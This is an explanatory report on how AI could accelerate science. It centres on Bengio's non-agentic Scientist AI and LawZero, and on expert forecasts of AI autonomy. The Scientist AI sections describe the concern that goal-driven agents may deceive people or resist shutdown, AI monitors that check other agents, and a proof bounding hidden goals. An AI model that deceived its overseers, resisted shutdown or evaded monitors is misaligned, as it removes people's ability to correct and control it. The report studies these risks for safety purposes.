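Good ranking requires accurate estimates of how likely the AI is to be right. Google DeepMind reports that scientists value AlphaFold partly because it gives a confidence level for each part of its prediction, but that nobody has found a way to do this for open-ended reasoning. Vivek Natarajan, one of Co-Scientist's leads, warns that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate the whole output.

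Human direction also slows research less when tests are scarce. A scientist who can run 100 experiments a year has to choose only about two a week, which can be done carefully, perhaps with AI ranking the options. Replacing the scientist in such a laboratory with an autonomous AI would speed up discovery only if the AI chose better experiments, since it would have to wait for the same equipment.

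Robots could change this by running more tests. Google DeepMind is investing in automated laboratories but concedes that they suit only some fields, cost a lot and are at an early stage. It recommends that governments open public laboratories to researchers with AI-generated ideas and pay for shared automated ones. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million toward a national network of such facilities. If the number of ideas grew as fast as research effort does in MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, laboratories would have to test five times as many each year to keep testing the same share.

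## What scientific benefits could a non-agentic "Scientist AI" deliver?

When AI supplies more ideas than a laboratory can test, its value depends on how well it can estimate which ones are worth testing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, whose main output would be such estimates. It would explain data and give probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own and almost no means of acting in the world.

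The researchers who proposed Scientist AI are mainly concerned with safety. They fear that AI agents trained to pursue goals could learn to deceive people or resist shutdown, and they want the benefits of advanced AI without that risk. They foresee Scientist AI helping scientists, checking the actions of less trustworthy AI agents, and helping researchers design safer AI.

### A model of the world that answers questions

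Scientist AI has two parts. A world model takes in observations and produces theories of cause and effect that could explain them, with a probability for each. An inference machine then uses the theories to answer questions. It receives a description of a situation, X, and a possible answer, Y, and returns the probability of Y:

P(Y | X) = sum over all theories of P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

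Suppose one theory has a probability of 70% and implies that a drug will work in nine patients out of ten, while a rival theory has a probability of 30% and implies one in ten. The drug's chance of working in a given patient is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. In practice there are far too many theories to add up, so a neural network would approximate the sum.

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and reduce the system's actions to reporting probabilities. To keep goals from forming, developers would train the system only to explain a fixed set of past data. Training would not depend on what happened after people used its answers, so the system could not learn to give answers that bring about a particular result. It would also keep no memory from one question to the next.

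*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that the proposal never explicitly defines the scope of the world model, which might include people's social and mental lives. A model of lung chemistry would be much easier to build than a model of everything.

### One research question, start to finish

Suppose a drug reduces scarring in human lung cells in a dish but does nothing in mice, and a biologist asks why. From the data so far, the world model might produce three theories (the percentages are invented):

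- The mouse's liver breaks the drug down before it reaches the lungs (50%).
- The drug does not fit the mouse version of the protein it targets (30%).
- The drug never worked, and the solvent caused the effect in the dish (20%).

The biologist then asks what each theory predicts for three possible experiments. If the lab measures how much of the drug reaches the mouse's lungs, the liver theory predicts a low level and the other two predict a normal one. If it tests the drug on mouse lung cells in a dish, only the protein theory predicts failure. If it repeats the mouse trial with twice as many animals, all three theories predict failure again.

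Bengio and colleagues would rank the experiments by information gain, which is how much a result is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The three theories together start with about 1.49 bits of uncertainty. Measuring the drug level has a 50% chance of settling the question. Otherwise, it leaves the protein theory at 60% and the solvent theory at 40%, which is 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.49 bits, so the gain is 1 bit. The test on mouse cells gains 0.88 bits. The larger mouse trial gains nothing, although it would take the longest and a frustrated laboratory might try it first.

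The biologist measures the drug level, finds that it is normal and adds the result to the data. This rules out the liver theory, and the test on mouse cells becomes the obvious next step.

No laboratory could list every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues propose training another network to suggest informative ones. Its training data would come from simulations in which the system picks a candidate experiment, picks a theory according to its probability, and predicts the result if that theory were true. Repeating this many times would show which experiments best distinguish between the theories. A copy of Scientist AI would screen out dangerous or unethical suggestions.

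This makes Scientist AI a human-directed tool, since the biologist chooses the question, can reject the suggestion, and runs the experiment. But if the list omits the real explanation, for example that the mice received the drug at the wrong time of day, the information gains will be wrong and the biologist will have no warning.

### Separating facts from claims

An ordinary language model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes. Bengio would train Scientist AI on much the same text but label it differently. He calls this method a "truthification pipeline" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, and later papers call it contextualization.

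The sentence "this drug reduces scarring" becomes "a 2019 paper reported that this drug reduces scarring", which is true whether or not the drug works. A separate label marks statements about the world itself. In the training data, this label covers only things that people can check, such as direct measurements, program outputs and formal proofs. The system also uses it for hypotheses, whose truth it has to estimate. To explain why somebody made a claim, the system must estimate the probability that the claim is true. The 2019 paper might exist because the drug works, because the sample was small, or because the cells were contaminated.

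A Scientist AI could benefit science by treating published opinion as evidence rather than as the answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the system could favor a competing theory over the scientific consensus if direct observations supported it better. This might reduce the sameness that Bisht and colleagues found when they asked leading models for hypotheses. It would not help with another problem they raised, that most failed experiments never reach the literature, because the system would still lack those data.

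Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm. They also assume that a system that learns the factual label mostly from mathematics, software and scientific data will use it properly in fields with few verified facts, and they say this needs testing. Bengio told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that if the assumption fails, the system will give probabilities far from 0 and 1. Such answers would be honest, but they would not help a scientist choose between two experiments.

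### What LawZero has produced

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership.

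So far the main results are theoretical. The July 2026 safety paper proves an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous system:

chance of a dangerous system ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous systems among systems that fit the data equally well, and C is the factor by which training could raise that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous system would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards them. The proof covers hidden goals but not honest mistakes, which matter more to a scientist. The separate argument that the system would be accurate holds fully only with unlimited data and computing power.

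In *The Scientist AI*, a plainer overview also published by LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide the system into a generator, which freely proposes ideas, and a neutral estimator, which judges them. They describe the work as under way. One experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity, which has little to do with making discoveries.

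LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a safety check on other companies' AI. Bengio described two planned tests to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion adjustable weights, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would retrain a larger existing model, which loses the mathematical guarantee but produces a more capable system. Both tests would measure honesty and general ability, but not whether scientists make discoveries faster.

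### Which benefits have evidence behind them

| Claimed benefit | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI without goals can advance science | Shown for narrow tasks | AlphaFold and similar tools |
| AI can propose theories and choose experiments without being an agent | Argued | The mathematics of information gain |
| It would weigh evidence instead of repeating common opinion | Argued | Separate labels for facts and claims |
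| Researchers could trust its help with AI safety | Argued | The July 2026 proof, if its assumptions hold |
| It would be more capable than today's models | Hoped; tests planned | Bengio's view that learning causes makes AI better in new situations |
| It would bring discoveries in medicine, climate change and cybersecurity | Hoped | LawZero's expectation |

AlphaFold is the best evidence for the Scientist AI proposal. Its creators won a Nobel Prize for it, even though it lacks two of the three ingredients of agency that Bengio and colleagues describe. It has intelligence in one domain, but it has no preference about what people do with its predictions and cannot run an experiment.

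AlphaFold had plentiful measurements to learn from and a clear definition of a correct answer. Scientist AI would have to produce theories in fields that have neither. Bengio and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a general Scientist AI trains narrow ones that each know only one area of science. These would be closer to AlphaFold than to a general scientist, and they might be enough for much of the work.

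### How large could the speedup be?

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that Scientist AI could help people "dramatically accelerate scientific progress". They give no figure for the acceleration in their summary, section on scientific research or conclusion. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the system a "research acceleration tool", also without a figure.

Amdahl's law gives a rough range for the speedup. Suppose people still choose directions and check results, which takes 10% of a project's time. Some of the rest is spent waiting for experiments. Suppose the remaining time is split evenly between reading, theorizing and planning, which Scientist AI could do almost instantly, and routine work such as writing code and preparing samples. A system that only answers questions leaves the routine work to people, unless other software or robots do it. The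 fields in the table are only examples.

| Share of time spent on experiments | Scientist AI answers questions only | Other machines also do the routine work | The same, with half the experiments | Autonomous AI, with the usual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (mathematics) | 1.8 | 10 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 10% (research on computers) | 1.7 | 5 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 40% (cell biology) | 1.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
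| 80% (studies of aging) | 1.05 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.25 |

A Scientist AI that only answered questions would speed up most projects less than twofold. The estimate for mathematics is probably too low, because an explanation of why a theorem is true can be most of a proof. If other machines did the routine work, the speedup would range from about 1.1 times in the slowest laboratory fields to about 10 times in mathematics. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, even a one-time tenfold gain across the whole economy would produce about 36 years of progress in a decade, well short of the century that Amodei expects.

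The fourth column is the best case for the proposal. Amdahl's law treats the experiments as fixed, but honest probabilities could show that some of them are unnecessary, as with the larger mouse trial. If Scientist AI halved the number of experiments that must be done in sequence, projects in slow fields would finish sooner than with an autonomous researcher that ran all of them. An autonomous researcher with equally good estimates would still be faster, since it could skip the same experiments and would not have to wait for people. The advantage therefore comes from accurate prediction, which does not require a system without goals. Bengio would add that people can rely on the predictions only if the system has no reason to distort them.

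### Can AI predict the results of research?

Nobody has shown that AI can make the predictions the fourth column requires. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on CUSP, a benchmark of more than 17,000 questions. The questions are based on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, across eight disciplines.

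The models did well at recognizing how an advance would come about. Given four plausible methods, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right one 79.2% of the time for advances after its training data ended, compared with 25% for guessing. But on yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49.1% of the time. None of the six models did better than 52.6%, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The models were also overconfident, and GPT-5.4's predicted dates were nine and a half months too late on average. Letting models search earlier literature helped but did not close the gap.

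In one example, GPT-5.4 was asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a new kind of drug could strengthen opioid pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. It answered no, saying such a specific finding was unlikely by then. It guessed November 2029, but the result came out in December 2025.

This example also shows that the test differs from how a biologist would use Scientist AI. GPT-5.4 had to predict whether somebody would do the work and publish it in time, while a biologist would ask what will happen if we run this experiment now. The models did much better at choosing between four methods, which is closer to the biologist's question. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on the yes-or-no questions about advances published before its training data ended, so the difficulty of predicting the future cannot fully explain the low score. Some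 of the false statements differed from the true ones by only a detail.

The results are still a reason for caution about using today's models to choose experiments. Information gain depends on the model's probabilities, so an overconfident model will make useful experiments look pointless. Bengio's training method is meant to reduce overconfidence, but LawZero has not tested it on scientific forecasts. Wu and colleagues tested models only up to GPT-5.4, and stronger ones have come out since. CUSP would be a good test for an early Scientist AI because the system's developers promise honest uncertainty more than knowledge.

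### Does research require acting?

Critics have long suspected that a system that only answers questions will be less intelligent than one that can experiment, because it cannot learn by trying things. A simulation in *EvoBelief* (2026) partly supports this. Researchers gave an AI a general law it had learned from other versions of a simulated reactor, then set it ten new tasks with no experiments allowed. It named the right variable but never found the right numbers, and it completed none of the tasks.

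In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio replied to this worry by distinguishing between making the best prediction from the available data and deciding which new data to collect. A good predictor can help with that decision by estimating information gain, and somebody else can run the experiment. *EvoBelief* is consistent with this reply because it shows that new data matter, but not that the AI has to gather them. Bengio also says the system could learn about actions from records of what other people and machines did. This partly answers the related objection that nobody can learn causes just by watching, since those records include experiments in which somebody deliberately changed something.

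The reply is most convincing where experiments are slow enough for a scientist to ask for advice before each one. In AI research, an agent can run hundreds of small tests overnight. A person would be far too slow for this, so something would have to act on the answers automatically.

Information gain also doesn't measure how important a question is. It can rank experiments for answering a given question, but an experiment that fully answers a trivial question may score higher than one that partly answers a vital one. Someone therefore has to decide which questions are worth answering, and the proposal leaves that to people.

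### From answers to actions

A question-answering system can become an agent if a program repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve a goal, carries out that action and adds the result to the next question. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed this as a danger and proposed having another copy of Scientist AI block harmful answers, along with security measures and laws. Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop the public from asking what an agent would do, for example how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug. A scientist could still ask whether a particular reaction will work, but not what a better chemist would try next, which is a natural way to ask for advice.

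Bengio no longer sees the loop only as a danger. He told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that LawZero's next step after the safety check is to build an agent on the predictor. The same network would estimate whether an action achieves the user's goal and whether it causes harm, and the agent would be trained to avoid actions whose harm the network could not estimate well. He thinks this can preserve the safety guarantee, but the July 2026 proof does not cover agents built on the predictor.

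If LawZero succeeds, it could produce an autonomous AI researcher with better safety arguments than today's systems have. If that researcher made decades of progress within a few years, this would support forecasts that assume autonomy and could not count as a benefit of non-agentic AI.

### Would anyone choose the slower system?

Even a safe and useful Scientist AI may lose to faster rivals. Bengio and colleagues wrote that competition between companies and countries favors more autonomous AI. But Bengio thinks companies might not have to give anything up by adopting Scientist AI. He expects it to reason better than an ordinary model and to cost about as much to train, since only the training goal and the labeling of the data change. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, doubted this because companies would presumably invest more in the method if it made AI more capable. Bengio replied that companies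 are too focused on small improvements to their current methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics. He would like a coalition of governments to fund a full-scale version, which he thinks would cost billions.

The pressure to use autonomous AI will vary by field, because autonomy adds little speed where experiments are slow. A laboratory that studies aging could keep its scientists in charge and lose little time, but autonomy adds much more speed in AI research, where companies compete hardest. Scientist AI therefore has the best chance of adoption in the fields where forecasters expect the smallest gains.

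*The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (2026) argues for "graded autonomy", an intermediate arrangement in which AI runs whole research cycles at machine speed but people set the priorities and can verify how it reached its results. Scientist AI could act as the check in such a system, approving an agent's routine experiments and holding back risky ones. Bengio agreed with Wiblin that building a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing bill, although he thinks one that only has to predict harm could be smaller.

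## Do fast and slow forecasters disagree mainly about autonomy?

Different assumptions about autonomy explain much of the disagreement about how fast AI research will go. Fast forecasters usually describe AI as a workforce, and slow forecasters describe it as a tool that people control. Autonomy explains less of the disagreement about the other sciences and the economy, where forecasters who assume equally autonomous AI still expect very different results.

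### Five questions in one forecast

Anyone who predicts fast or slow science is answering five questions at once:

- When will AI be able to do a researcher's whole job?
- Will people let it work unsupervised?
- How much will experiments and computing power hold it back?
- How quickly will new ideas get harder to find?
- How fast will results spread into use?

Autonomy involves both ability and permission, so it covers the top two questions.

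The table gives six positions. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave his in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted. Patel's comes from the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

| Forecaster | When AI can do the work | Unsupervised work | Experiments and computing power | Ideas getting harder | Spread |
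|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Assumed; they want companies to slow down | A real limit, eased by better choice of experiments | Decides whether progress keeps accelerating | Fast |
| Patel | Equal to the best AI researchers within a couple of years; to the best experts in every field by 2030 | Unstated | Weak limit in AI research, where results are easy to measure | Many easy gains left in AI research | Doubts that slow adoption is the real obstacle |
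| Amodei | Decent chance by 2027 or 2028 | Yes, for days or weeks | Main limit; holds the speedup to about ten | Many discoveries are overdue | Faster than any earlier technology, but not instant |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Calculation starts when AI matches human research effort | Assumed | Raise the effort needed about tenfold | Much harder, but effort grows faster | Not modeled |
| Erdil | Median of 2040 for full automation | Unstated; expects full automation | Strong limit; doubts that better software alone is enough | Unstated | Depends on many changes across the economy |
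| Narayanan and Kapoor | Many jobs stay with people for at least 50 years | People keep control | Real-world feedback sets the pace | Doubt that this is why science slowed | Decades |

Only Narayanan and Kapoor clearly expect people to stay in control. The others assume or expect that AI will do the work itself, but their forecasts range from an explosion next year to full automation in 2040.

### What the two camps wrote together

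In July 2025, a workshop at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, looked for strong disagreements about the near future between people on the two sides but found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought together Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the forecasters behind AI 2027. They published the result as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) in the magazine Asterisk.

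They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do so faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect AI to work mostly as a tool that speeds up AI research, but not dramatically, because whenever it takes over one part of the research, another part becomes the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the world would not be normal at all.

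The best evidence that autonomy is the dividing line is that both sides predict modest change without it and upheaval with it. But strong AGI includes much more than autonomy. An AI that worked alone for weeks but could not learn from its mistakes would not qualify. The two sides also disagree about where strong AGI could come from. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can create it in a laboratory because it would need a long feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. AI 2027 forecasts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. So the disagreement about when AI becomes autonomous is partly about data and experiments.

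The two sides mostly agree on how much autonomy AI should be allowed. Both say that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centers and AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control, while the AI 2027 group fears that people will lose it. The group's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though in the same post Lifland and colleagues call for a pause.

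AI researchers also see pressure to give up control. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. One professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at research for their own use. A few managers would then decide how much autonomy AI gets in AI research, whereas regulators and hospitals would have a say in medicine.

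The interviews suggest that autonomy is not the main point of disagreement. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would go from assistant to autonomous developer. Their predictions diverged only after that point, with academics more doubtful than company researchers about explosive growth. However, only 25 of the 182 people invited accepted, so those who took part were probably unusually interested in the subject.

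### The pilot survey on six years in two

One way to measure how much an assumption matters is to ask for a forecast, then ask again assuming it is true. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in a small pilot with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, generalists with an exceptional record of accuracy. They asked participants for the probability that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speedup.

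The pilot measured progress in "effective compute", which counts both larger computers and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. This closed most of the gap, which METR takes as a sign that AI performance on such projects is the evidence to watch.

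The numbers are also weak evidence of what each group believed beforehand. An overall probability is an average of the chance if the condition holds and the chance if it fails, weighted by how likely the condition is. If superforecasters thought a tripling was impossible without such AI, then going from 8% to 18% implies that they gave the AI a 44% chance (0.08 ÷ 0.18). The implied chance is lower if they thought a tripling could happen anyway. By the same reasoning, experts either were nearly sure that AI would pass the test or thought that passing it would make little difference. This is only rough, because medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other.

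The gap reopened when the forecasters had to assume a stronger condition, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The experts among the forecasters then thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more skeptical. The experts evidently saw a large difference between AI finishing a month-long project and AI replacing the person who assigns it.

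The groups also disagreed about what would follow. On the pilot's questions about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, every superforecaster median was below 0.5% and every expert median was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to suppose that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, but the gap remained. The pilot had 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, so the exact figures are not robust.

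The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the pilot as evidence that experts disagree. It adds that researchers have to handle ambiguous goals and can wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm helps, and that tests of AI's abilities tend to miss these difficulties.

### Economists who grant the autonomy

A much larger survey had a similar result for the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It described three scenarios for 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and an effective collaborator in the moderate one. In the rapid scenario, autonomous AI researchers finish years-long projects in months or even days, and robots can do nearly any physical job.

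On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%. AI experts gave the two scenarios a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. Even if the rapid scenario came true, the typical economist expected the American economy to grow by only 3.5% a year in 2050, compared with 2.5% otherwise.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade would need productivity to grow by about 13% a year. Economists were much less certain about the rapid scenario than about their other forecasts, but even the 90th percentile of their combined estimates for 2050 was 8.4%. They therefore considered the fast forecast unlikely even when supposing that autonomous researchers exist.

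Karger and colleagues found that the disagreement between experts came more from different views of what very capable AI would do than from different views of how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper lists the economists' reasons, including slow adoption, an aging population, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to bring scientific breakthroughs.

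Economic growth is an imperfect measure of scientific progress, since a cure can save many lives without adding much to output. In a later survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the institute's panel thought rapid AI progress could raise life expectancy by ten years.

### Erdil: full automation, but later

In the November 2026 debate, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected. They differed mainly on how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at 10% to 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

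Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI, without more computing power or real-world data, long enough to bring perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to call this likely. Kokotajlo expects AI research to become fully automated in 2027 or soon after, and thinks weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

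Fast and slow forecasters both describe AI that does the research by itself. They disagree about whether limited chips and data and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would stop it. The evidence is poor, since the estimates Chan and colleagues cite are consistent with a feedback loop that either grows or fades.

Erdil's forecast is also slow only by comparison. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

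Erdil also disagrees with the fast forecasters about where AI's value will come from. In 2025 he and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, argued that most of it would come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, with research contributing much less. On the Dwarkesh Podcast with Erdil that year, Tamay Besiroglu said the Industrial Revolution involved more than an increase in horsepower, since farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at about the same time. He and Erdil likewise expected very smart AI to be only one of many changes.

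Erdil and Barnett's argument requires more autonomy than Amodei's forecast, because AI would have to do most jobs, not only research, yet it leads to a later date. It also means that the economy could change enormously without science making decades of progress in a few years, so a forecaster could be right about one and wrong about the other.

### Why Patel changed his mind

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel was "moderately bearish in the short term". He argued that AI companies were paying for special training to teach models each skill, such as using a web browser or Excel, and that this would be pointless if they were close to AI that learns as people do. Early in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected it to arrive by 2030.

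Patel changed position for reasons other than AI learning to choose its own questions. The essay quotes Ord's view that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability, and argues that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of settled conjectures has limited value to them. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe makes a better model, which they can find out by trying many recipes.

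If that is right, much of the speedup in AI research could come before AI is fully autonomous. People would decide what counts as an improvement, and AI would do the searching. This fits what METR found at Anthropic, where progress doubled while people were still in charge.

The best objection, made by the critic Cindy Wu, is that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers Wu by pointing to existing measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, and suggesting others, such as how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. People would still choose these measures, but one good measure can guide thousands of experiments, so choosing them would slow AI down less than choosing each experiment would.

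Wu adds that good measures depend on data and training environments, and that Patel skips the hard part by saying AI will automate the data work. Patel paid for a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering data better and generating it with other models, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields. The findings may not apply to the private data of leading companies, or to later stages of training, where models learn particular skills.

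Patel's second step is less secure. He concedes that GPT-6 cannot do his video editor's job, but expects automated AI research to fix such gaps by making as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. Erdil's doubts about fixed computing power and data apply directly to that step, as does Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about real-world feedback.

### Changing one assumption at a time

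MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation allows a rough comparison between human direction and the other limits. If research effort rises smoothly, fivefold a year, it gives about 280 years of progress in a decade. To see the effect of harder ideas, suppose that β is 4.8 instead of 2.4, so ideas get harder twice as fast, and that growth still starts at 1.25% a year. After ten years,

A^4.8 = 1 + 0.06 × (exp(12.07) − 1) / 1.207 ≈ 8,700

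Here 0.06 is 4.8 × 1.25%, and 1.207 is the yearly growth rate of R^0.75. Technology (A) ends up 6.6 times as advanced, equivalent to about 150 years of ordinary progress. The table compares this with results from earlier calculations.

| Assumption changed | Years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|
| None | About 280 |
| Laboratories and equipment do not grow | 170 to 190 |
| Ideas get harder twice as fast | About 150 |
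| People direct the work, and AI multiplies their output 100 times, once | 83 |
| AI researchers end up mostly waiting for results | About 70 |
| People direct the work, and AI multiplies their output 10 times, once | 36 |

The rows come from slightly different versions of the calculation, and the size of each change is arbitrary, so small differences between rows mean little. Human direction removes most of the forecast progress even with a hundredfold gain in output. Waiting for experiments removes about as much, and no amount of autonomy would prevent that loss. Much of the public argument is about when AI will become capable and how long results take to spread, and the equation includes neither.

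### How the surveys have held up

Recent evidence counts against slow forecasts of what AI can do. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. What the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

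The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel has also underestimated AI progress. In the late 2025 survey for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks as long as 3.4 hours 80% of the time by the end of the year. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey ended. The same experts expected AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work around 2050, and superforecasters said 2047. Both groups had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society since the previous summer, and they did so before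 most of this year's results in mathematics.

Both camps in the joint statement also made this mistake when they wrote that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's October results in mathematics already cast doubt on that, though people had chosen the problems.

These errors concern only what AI can do, and they do little to test Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that results will take decades to spread. In both the pilot and the economists' survey, respondents were asked to imagine more capable AI, and Karger and colleagues told their respondents to allow for regulation and social norms that might delay its use. Neither survey included a question about how much progress would follow if AI could do month-long projects but a person had to approve each next step. Asking both camps this question would show how much of their disagreement depends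 on human direction.
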